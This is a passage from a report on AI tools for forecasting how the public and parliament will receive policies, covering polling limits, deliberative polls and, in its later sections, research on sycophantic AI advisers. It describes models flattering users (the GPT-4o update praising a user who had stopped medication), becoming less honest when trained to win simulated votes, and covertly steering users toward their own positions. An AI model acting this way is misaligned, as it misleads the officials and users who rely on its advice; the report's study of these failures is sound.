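Speeches may also fail to reveal a rebellion, because in some parliaments party leaders keep dissenters from speaking. Swiss leaders have little control over who speaks. *Institutional Foundations of Legislative Speech* predicts that where leaders do have this control, members get less time to speak the more they disagree with the leadership. In Germany in 2011, the president of parliament gave time to two members of the governing coalition who opposed its euro policy. According to an account on the Cambridge Blog, party leaders unanimously criticised the decision, and even those who agreed with the rebels expressed concern. The same account places Britain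 closer to the United States, where individual candidates matter more. British speeches are therefore probably a better guide to members' opinions than German ones, but still an uncertain guide to their votes.

A politician's party may predict their position better than a language model does. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked models to place 225 Swiss members of parliament on a left-right scale calculated from real votes. Assigning each member their party's average position gave an average error of 0.30. GPT-5 with a few examples had an error of 0.61, and adding a summary of the member's speeches reduced it only to 0.60. The best version used facts such as committee membership instead and had an error of 0.58.

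The comparison somewhat favoured the party averages, because they came from the same votes the models were meant to reproduce, but a whip would have similar information from past votes. The best model's positions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real ones, but much of that comes from telling left-wing parties from right-wing ones. The model was worse at placing members within the Social Democrats, and a minister looking for rebels needs to know about differences within a party.

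Speeches are still worth reading for their arguments about the policy. An MP may correctly explain why a speed limit would fail on a certain kind of road and still vote for the bill.

### Warnings that nobody tests

All these studies could compare forecasts with what people later said or did. A government often can't, because the forecast affects which policies it announces.

Suppose a department considers 100 options. A tool predicts that 30 will meet hostility, and officials drop them. The department announces the other 70, which the tool expects to go down well, and 63 of them do. The tool seems to be right 90% of the time. But nobody knows how the public would have received the 30 dropped options. If x of those warnings were correct, the tool's true accuracy is

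(63 + x) / 100

which could be anything from 63%, if every warning was mistaken, to 93%, if every one was right. This is the missing-outcome problem. When the tool wrongly predicts approval, an angry public exposes the mistake. When it wrongly predicts hostility, the policy disappears and the mistake is never exposed.

An official deciding whether to pander by abandoning a sound option most needs to know how often the tool's warnings are right. In the earlier example, pandering was worthwhile only if the warnings were right more than about 77% of the time. The department's record can't be used to work out how often they are right, because it contains only cases in which the tool gave no warning.

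The tool's apparent accuracy can even rise as its true accuracy falls. Suppose its developers respond to the seven failures by making it more cautious. It now warns against 20 more options, including six of the seven that failed and 14 that the public would have welcomed. The department announces only 50 options, the public welcomes 49 of them, and the apparent accuracy rises to 98%. The true accuracy has fallen by eight points, because the tool has corrected six mistakes and made 14 new ones. Developers who hear complaints only about false reassurance have good reason to make a tool too pessimistic.

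Officials may also respond to a warning by changing the policy or its presentation. If the public then accepts the policy, that reaction can't show whether the warning was wrong or led to a change that worked.

Human advice has the same problem. When a whip talks a minister out of a bill, nobody finds out whether the whip was right. But a cheap AI tool can issue far more warnings, and its apparent track record may give them more authority than they deserve.

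A department could narrow the range by polling the public on some of the dropped options, say ten of the 30, chosen at random. If six of the ten warnings proved right, the best estimate would be that 18 of the 30 were right, for an overall accuracy of 81%. Ten is a small sample, and a poll on an unannounced policy records only people's first reactions, but the results would give the department its first evidence about the warnings. Warnings about Parliament are harder to test because MPs don't vote on bills that nobody introduces, although whips could ask some MPs privately how they would vote.

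## First reactions, considered opinion and opinion after experience

A department that polls the public about an unannounced policy learns what people say within seconds of hearing about it. They might say something different after a weekend of discussing it, and different again after living with it for a year. A reception forecast can predict any of these three opinions, but synthetic polls usually predict the first, because their makers check them against ordinary surveys. An accurate synthetic poll may therefore still predict considered opinion poorly.

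### Opinions on a law that doesn't exist

The polling company YouGov once asked people in Britain whether the Public Affairs Act 1975, which does not exist, should be repealed. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9% said yes and 9% said no. YouGov was repeating an American experiment from around 1980. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that a third of a sample in the Cincinnati area took sides on a fictitious law. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) also found that a significant minority of Britons were willing to evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

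Some of these answers are real opinions applied to the wrong subject, rather than guesses. Smith describes a question about the Monetary Control Act, an obscure but real American bill on bank regulation. Many people supported it because its name led them to think it would curb inflation, which they wanted.

YouGov also told some respondents that politicians from one party wanted to repeal the imaginary act. Labour voters who heard nothing about parties divided almost evenly, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. Among those told that Conservatives wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. Among those told that Labour politicians wanted it, 19% were for it and 4% against. The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that a first reaction can depend on who announces a policy as well as on what the policy is.

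Researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive surveys, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. If people had been changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two, but in general they did not.

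Converse proposed that the public contains one group with fixed opinions and another that answers at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

because half of the random group will repeat their answer by luck. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so 70% of respondents would have no opinion. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. It fitted less well on the others, where a few people probably had changed their minds.

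Other researchers used the same data to argue that the questions were at fault, because someone with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently each time. Smith finds good evidence that many answers come from people with no opinion, but thinks people range from having no opinion, to having a weak and confused one, to having a firm one. The dispute matters to officials because they can rewrite a vague question, but no wording will reveal an opinion that people don't have.

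Offering "don't know" as an answer helps. Smith reports that this typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Some of them will understand the issue but be torn, so "don't know" doesn't always mean indifference.

The same problem can affect polls on real laws. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott warn that pollsters may manufacture public opinion when they try to measure it. They studied this through experiments on the USA Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. People will be even less familiar with a proposal that a department has just thought of. Even if a synthetic poll predicted their answers exactly, the minister would still know little about what they will think once they understand the proposal. First reactions matter for the first week's headlines and the letters MPs receive, but they are a weak reason to drop an option for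 good.

### How a deliberative poll works

Deliberative polling is a way to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to consider it properly. The organisers begin with an ordinary survey of a random sample. They then give the participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views have already checked these materials for balance.

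The participants meet, usually over a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. Moderators, trained to hide their own views, lead each group through the competing arguments. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again confidentially. The groups don't vote or try to reach a consensus.

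*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. All but three completed the event. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times but did not receive the materials or take part in the discussions. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and the researchers focused on the 26 that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats.

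These are some of the largest shifts among the participants.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government-funded bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| A federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admitting fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
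| Rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |

The control group's opinions hardly changed. Democrats who turned against the more ambitious economic proposals worried about the cost, and some doubted that a single minimum wage would suit every part of the country.

But these are the most dramatic results. Over all 26 proposals, a party's average rating moved by only about 0.9 points on the 0 to 10 scale, and 43 of the 52 party averages (two per proposal) stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Someone who assumed that deliberation would change nothing would therefore have been right 83% of the time about which side a party took.

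First reactions are often a fair guide to considered opinion on familiar, divisive issues, but when they mislead, the error can be very large. Republicans' average rating of extra visas for low-skilled workers rose from 4.5 before the weekend to 6.4 after it. A minister who had dropped the idea to please them would have been responding to opposition that discussion could remove. Opinion moved most on the bond for newborns, which was probably one of the less familiar proposals. New government policies may be more like the bond than like the long-running disputes.

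### Objections to deliberative polls

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes. If most members already lean one way, they will hear more arguments for that side, and they may also adjust their views to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll counters both causes, because the briefings and moderators supply arguments for each side and the confidential questionnaire reduces the pressure to conform.

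The Dallas results support them. The two parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Participants who had started at the extremes, with a rating of 0 or 10, moved closer on all 26. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because a person who starts at 0 can only stay there or move up. But the same is true of the control group, and the difference between the groups was still statistically significant on every proposal.

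A more serious problem is that the new opinions faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. After ten months, the participants' policy opinions appear to have changed no more than the control group's.

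After a deliberative poll, people go back to their usual friends and news sources, forget much of what they heard, and may drift back towards their old opinions. Fishkin and colleagues answer that this doesn't undermine public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people recommend while the arguments are fresh. This is a good defence of deliberative polls as advice, but they can't replace forecasts of how the public will react. If people who spent a weekend on a subject don't hold on to their considered opinion, a minister can hardly expect it from people who never attended.

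Participants may also stop resembling the voters they represent. About a year after the weekend, they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group preferred Biden by only 4. The researchers attribute part of the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and gained confidence in their own opinions. But the groups differed at the start. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher in the control group, which was also slightly more conservative. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimated that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the chance of intending to vote for Biden by only about two percentage points.

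Considered opinion would not prove that a policy has merit, even if it lasted and the sample was perfectly representative. The Democrats in Dallas may have been right that bonds for newborns cost too much, since how much to spend on them is partly a question of values. Whether the bonds would help poor children get a better start in life is a question of fact, and a weekend's discussion can't settle it if the experts don't know the answer. A policy may also affect people the sample excludes. America in One Room invited only registered voters, so undocumented immigrants took no part in its discussion of whether to send them home, although some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

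Considered opinion is better evidence of a policy's merit than a first reaction. Participants in a deliberation have heard the main objections, so their remaining disagreements are more likely to reflect what they value. An official assessing the policy can use what they said about cost or local conditions, but should check it as carefully as any other claim.

### Opinion after living with a policy

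Stockholm charged drivers to enter and leave the inner city during a trial from January to July 2006. Shortly before it began, only about a third of residents supported the charge. Traffic across the boundary then fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, about 53% of valid votes in the city favoured keeping the charge, and it became permanent in August 2007. By 2011, surveys put support at around 70%, so an accurate poll in late 2005 would have been a very bad forecast of later opinion.

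The change in opinion has at least two plausible explanations. Residents may have seen that the streets were clearer and concluded that the charge worked, in which case their support is evidence of merit. Or they may have got used to the charge, as people do with most taxes. The measured fall in traffic is better evidence of merit than the rise in support, because it doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Residents of the suburbs, who paid the charge without living on the quieter streets, were less enthusiastic, and several neighbouring municipalities voted against it in their own referendums.

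New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, postponed a similar charge in June 2024, weeks before its planned start, then introduced it at a lower price in January 2025. In December 2024, pollsters at Siena College found that voters statewide opposed the charge, 51% to 29%. In March 2025, they found that New York City voters favored keeping it, 42% to 35%, while voters statewide favored ending it, 40% to 33%.

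Opposition seems to have softened, but the evidence is weaker than in Stockholm. Siena had changed its question from whether people supported the charge to whether it should stay, and people may accept an existing charge that they would not have chosen. In the same month, Quinnipiac University pollsters found that city voters opposed the charge by 54% to 41%.

Experience can also turn people against a policy. In November 2020, 58% of Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of illegal drugs. In an Emerson College poll in August 2023, 56% of the state's voters wanted to repeal it completely, and in 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again. The synthetic opioid fentanyl spread through Oregon in the same years, so voters may have blamed the measure for deaths that would have happened without it. Their change of mind is strong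 evidence that the policy had become hard to sustain, but weaker evidence that it had failed.

It would therefore be a mistake to tell ministers that the public always comes to accept a policy it first opposed. Reformers prefer to cite Stockholm, and governments often abandon unpopular policies before anyone can find out whether opinion would have recovered. To predict how voters will see a policy at the next election, a politician must first forecast its effects. In Stockholm, that would have meant predicting that traffic would fall by a fifth, and then predicting how residents would feel about it. Because a forecast of opinion after experience depends on a good merit assessment, it is much harder to produce than a synthetic poll, but it is probably also less likely to lead officials away from sound options.

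### Can AI simulate deliberation?

Špecián notes in *Digital Homunculi* that deliberation experiments with several dozen to several hundred participants often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He proposes simulating the participants with language models, which would let researchers test new democratic procedures quickly and retest them after each change. Such simulations might precede studies with real people, complement them and in some cases even replace them.

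In *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues are more cautious. They would simulate a small representative group of residents to compare rules for running a discussion, such as how to recruit participants or how many sessions to hold, and do not intend the simulation to replace the residents. To check it, they suggest simulating a past event, such as a town's vote on how to spend part of its budget, and comparing the result with what happened. That is a sensible first step, but if developers keep adjusting a simulation until it matches one event, the match does not show that it will predict the next one.

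Both papers are proposals, and the same group of researchers has warned that simulated participants agree too readily and lose minority views, which could be mistaken for successful deliberation. Adding a balanced briefing to each synthetic respondent's prompt is not enough either. According to Fishkin and colleagues, when earlier deliberative polls separated the effect of information from that of discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

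America in One Room offers a way to test a simulation properly. The developers would give it the participants' first answers and the briefing materials, then ask it to predict the final answers. It would have to do better than the assumption that nobody changes their mind, which got a party's side right 83% of the time and was wrong about its average rating by 0.9 points. The hardest part would be identifying the nine cases in which a party changed sides. The same adjustment wouldn't work for every subject, since the participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four. A fair test would also need a deliberation held after the model's training ended, because the Dallas results have been public for years and the model may have learned them.

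AI may be more useful for making deliberation among real people cheaper. Stanford's online platform uses an automated moderator to run small-group video discussions, which saves the cost of travel and hotels. Fishkin and colleagues report that the platform has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. For an important decision, a department could use it to learn what people think after discussion instead of relying on a simulation.

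### Finding a statement that people will endorse

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps groups of real people find common ground. Each member first writes a private opinion on a question. A language model uses these opinions to draft several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine drafts and selects a revised version in the same way.

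Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest but useful advantage given that the AI is much cheaper to run. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reports that such statements also helped people converge on the same side of an argument.

The second model forecasts reception by predicting which statement its subjects will endorse. Unlike the subjects of a synthetic poll, they are present, have explained their opinions and can reject the result. The model does not predict how a policy would work.

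Suppose a town of 100 residents is discussing speed limits, and the machine has three drafts to choose from.

| Draft | Residents who would endorse it | Injuries prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| A 20mph limit on every residential street | 55 | 12 |
| A 20mph limit near schools | 75 | 5 |
| "Our streets should be safe, and traffic should keep moving" | 95 | 0 |

A system that selects the most widely endorsed statement will choose the third draft, which commits the town to nothing, and a more accurate model of the residents would only make that choice more certain. The first draft isn't necessarily the best policy either, because the table leaves out journey times and the cost of enforcement. Somebody has to estimate those separately, since they can't be worked out from the residents' endorsements.

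One way to avoid empty agreement is to ask for several statements instead of one. Summerfield and colleagues describe another system, which produces a set of statements that together represent a group's range of opinion. An official reading them would see that some residents want lower speed limits everywhere and others want them only near schools, and could find out why.

Even the third draft is useful, because 95 residents have agreed on two aims for a merit assessment. An analyst can now work out how much each limit would improve safety and slow traffic, then take those figures back to the residents, who still have to weigh one aim against the other.

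## How framing and training tilt an AI adviser towards approval

The Habermas Machine is explicitly designed to find the statement that most people in a group will endorse. Training can also tilt ordinary chatbots towards answers that people approve of, and an official who asks one for the best policy may not notice. The result can be sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when another answer would be more accurate.

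### How preference training works

The further training that developers give a language model usually includes preference training, which trains the model to produce answers that human or simulated judges rate highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question, a and b, and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

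P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score reflects whatever raters like, including agreement, because the formula has no term for truth. Suppose raters choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.41. Suppose they also choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that disagrees 65% of the time, a lead of 0.62. If the two effects add, an inaccurate answer that agrees with the user will outscore an accurate one that disagrees by 0.21, and raters will prefer it 55% of the time.

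Training can turn that mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the standard penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the more agreeable of two answers scores 0.21 higher, the chance that the model picks it over the other rises from 50% to 89%.

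Those figures are invented, and real raters seem to care less about agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In all three sets, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

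The exceptions depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Asking people what they prefer therefore does not inevitably produce a sycophantic model, but a department that buys a model may never learn whom its developer asked.

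### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of preference training was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth".

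OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

The tests before release had mostly gone well, and users in a small trial liked the new model, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". User satisfaction was a poor test for sycophancy because users may like flattery. A department that judged an AI adviser mainly by its officials' ratings could make the same mistake.

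OpenAI's account is the main evidence about the cause, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published any technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. The update didn't affect Parlex, which used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

### Pleasing the official, pleasing the audience and finding the best policy

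An AI adviser to a government could aim to please the official who uses it, to please the audience whose reaction it forecasts, or to recommend the policy with the most merit. Suppose an official wants a 20mph limit on every residential street, MPs would prefer a road-safety advertising campaign, and the evidence favours speed cameras near schools. A model that flatters the official will recommend the speed limit, one that tries to please MPs will recommend the advertisements, and one that judges merit well will recommend the cameras.

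An AI adviser's flattery can make an unpopular policy more likely if the official already likes it. Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model's answers move towards the user's view, so a model could pass them and still favour whatever Parliament would accept.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the official justification for each. Another model scored the results by how closely they matched the real justifications, and the best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. This shows that a model can often predict how a bill's sponsors will defend it. But the official justification is an argument for the bill, so matching it is weak evidence of whether the bill is good or how Parliament will receive it.

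### Training a model to win simulated votes

If developers replace human raters with synthetic respondents, a model can learn to please an audience made up entirely of software. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave two small open models the biographies of real political candidates and had them write campaign statements. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read pairs of statements and voted. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning statements. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict what the voters thought of each statement.

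The second method worked best for Llama, one of the two models. After training, Llama won 54.9% of contests against its untrained version. The share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share containing populist rhetoric rose from 23% to 25%, although the prompt had told the model to stay truthful. The "22.3% more disinformation" reported in El and Zou's abstract is a relative increase for the other model.

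Training also increased misleading claims when the models wrote sales pitches. In social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for one model and fell for the other. El and Zou tested the trained models on real people only in the sales task, where participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of comparisons. Real voters might have been less impressed by the campaign statements than the personas were.

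The experiment is good evidence that training a model to win over a simulated audience can make it less honest, even when nobody asks it to deceive. It is weaker evidence about government tools, because an officer who tries a draft on GovTech's Echo isn't training a model. But an officer who generates fifty drafts and keeps the one that gets the best response from the personas is also selecting for approval, on a smaller scale. A draft that gets a better response by leaving out a policy's main drawback has a good chance of being chosen.

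*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes a model trained on what audiences clicked on and warns that the model predicts "clicks, not reader benefit or quality".

### What makes a model agree

To flatter an official, a model needs some clue to what the official thinks. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) compared two kinds of clue, using 450 dilemmas about American policy and 13 models. Each model commented on a neutral news item, and some versions of the prompt added the user's personal opinion, a description of the user's political type, or both. Three language models, two of them among the 13, scored each reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

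Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others in response to labels, so a model that shifted little with one could still shift with the other. When the user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Because labels alone can shift a model's answers, officials who keep their opinions to themselves may still get slanted advice if the model infers their politics. This could be a concern for Parlex, which can include the official's role in its prompt, but a job title reveals much less than "Faith and Flag Conservatives", one of the labels in the study.

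Other personal details can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often.

Small changes in wording also matter. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 factual questions to 14 models and suggested wrong answers in various ways. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the prompt stated what "we think" the answer is and then asked what "we" think it is. This could be a serious problem for civil servants, who routinely write "we" for their department, but the test's wording probably exaggerates it, because a model that repeats what "we" think has arguably answered the question as asked.

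A model can agree with a user for reasons other than a pull towards approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four recent models that either the user or only a private grader would see their answers. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. False claims attributed to a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, shifted them far more than the user's belief did. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight.

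If so, making a model less sycophantic may also make it worse at accepting corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. An adviser that ignores an official's prejudice against speed limits might also ignore the official when they correctly point out that the accident figures are out of date.

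The way people check answers could also encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a formal model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable in the user's field as it does in advertisements. Suppose an official expects a speed limit to cut injuries by 10%, while the AI's honest estimate is 20%. An answer of 15% would be sycophantic, because it moves from the honest estimate towards the official's expectation, while 25% would be an exaggeration.

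If the official checks every answer at the same rate, the company does best by having the AI exaggerate. A well-informed adviser relies less on what the official already believes, so bold answers make the AI look well informed. But if the official checks surprising answers much more often, the company does better by moving some answers towards what the official expects, where they will attract less scrutiny. Cheng and Reshidi don't show that any company does this, but their result is a reason to worry about officials who ask for evidence only when they dislike the answer.

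### Whether sycophantic advice distorts decisions

Flattery from an AI adviser does harm only if people act on it, and the best-known evidence that they respond to it comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

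The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. That would make the problem hard to correct, since people would keep returning to the model that misled them.

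Everyone in those experiments received a reply about the quarrel, so the results show the effect of adding flattery to advice, but not whether flattering advice is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared AI advice with no advice, using 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, and the others decided without one.

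The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with the AI than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

The likely explanation is that the AI also told people things they didn't know. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting with it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants may also have expected some flattery and discounted it. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, the convergence weakened, but participants were not measurably further apart than those who had no chat. They also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like the amount of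 flattery ordinary models provide and not want more.

This is encouraging for two officials who disagree about speed limits, because even a flattering adviser might bring their views closer together. But it only partly answers the worry about merit. Views can converge without improving, and outside the tasks with a correct answer, nobody could say whether the participants had chosen better. The experiment also tested only whether the AI pushed people further towards their own preference. An AI that steered both officials towards whatever MPs liked would also make their views converge.

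### Covert steering towards the model's own choice

A model can also make people's opinions more alike by steering everyone towards the same view. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models in November 2026 on 220 questions with no agreed answer. They first forced each model to pick a side, and treated the side it usually picked as its own position. Then, in new conversations, they asked the model to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who had to decide.

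All six models could argue for either side while showing almost no trace of their own preference. But when a user wanted help thinking through a public policy question, three mostly followed the user's leaning, one tended to push its own position and two usually gave no verdict. The kind of response an official gets could therefore depend on which company's model the department bought.

Across all the questions, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own pick, but in only 16% when it matched. In 85% of the one-sided criticisms, the model did not state its own view. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering.

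Covert steering is a different failure from sycophancy, and it can work in the opposite direction. An adviser that covertly steers pulls an official towards its own choice, whether or not anyone will approve of it, whereas a sycophantic adviser helps the official do what they already wanted. Some steering may be useful, since a model that has found a real flaw in the official's position should point it out. But an official can't easily tell useful criticism from a slant that came from training, especially when the model presents its case as neutral analysis.

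### Three questions an official could ask

The wording of the question also determines which kind of answer a model gives. An official could ask "How will MPs react?", "Which option works best?" or "Which should we choose?" Answering "How will MPs react?" takes a forecast of reception, which doesn't establish the merit of any option. "Which option works best?" calls for an assessment of merit, but the model has to choose the policy's aims if the official doesn't state them.

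"Which should we choose?" leaves more to the model, because it also has to decide how much reception should count. Take the three options from the earlier table, where A had a value of 100 and a 30% chance of passing, B had 60 and 70%, and C had 20 and 95%. Suppose the model in effect takes a weighted average of the two numbers. It will choose A if merit gets more than 50% of the weight, B if merit gets between 38% and 50%, and C if merit gets less than 38%. A fairly small change in the weight on merit, from 35% to 55%, therefore moves the recommendation from the policy with the lowest value to the one with the highest. The official sees the recommendation, and perhaps some fluent reasons for it, but not the weight.

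Asking about merit has its own risk, as Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found when they compared two kinds of prompt in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They invented 100 American voters and asked four models how each would vote on various policies, which is the question a delegate would ask. They also asked how much each outcome would benefit the voter in the short and long term, which is closer to what a trustee would ask.

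On subjects where experts largely agree, putting more weight on long-term benefit moved the answers towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the invented voters to nearly 100%. But on disputed subjects, the same change moved the answers towards the model's default position. For example, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

Both results may have the same cause. On every subject with an expert consensus, the models' default position already matched the experts', so moving towards the default was bound to look like better judgement. The models are old, and newer ones may better separate sound judgement from their own defaults. Still, an official who asks "Which option works best?" should expect less influence from public opinion and possibly more from the model's own leanings.

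### Testing whether a forecast changes a merit ranking

The worry about AI advice would be much stronger if a reception forecast changed a model's judgement of merit, even when the official had asked only about merit. No published experiment seems to test this directly.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of models that judge which of two answers is better. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that even the strongest reasoning model it tested, DeepSeek-R1, became much less accurate when the prompt falsely said that most people believed a wrong answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran a similar test in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). They told models that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They counted a model as biased if the claim clearly changed more than five verdicts in 100, beyond those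 that changed when they simply repeated the question.

None of the five language models from 2026 met that definition of bias, but five of eight typed decision models did. Typed decision models are cheaper systems that give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built from it changed 26 and 27. A department that replaced a language model with a typed decision model could therefore make its merit assessments more sensitive to popularity without realising it.

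These results are reassuring about current language models, but not conclusive. Lukassen and colleagues' models chose between two given answers, one of which was known to be better. Policy options are harder to rank, and models changed their answers most often when their initial confidence was low. Shapira and colleagues' finding is also somewhat concerning, because a forecast from an official tool may look like a credible source.

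A fairly simple test could directly measure how much a forecast of political reception affects a model's judgment of merit. Researchers would collect sets of policy options with the evidence on each, and a panel of experts who had seen no forecasts would choose the best option in each set. The model would then rank each set on merit twice, in separate conversations, once with a forecast that the experts' choice would be unpopular and once without any forecast. If it ranked the experts' choice first 80% of the time without the forecast and 65% of the time with it, the effect would be 15 percentage points.

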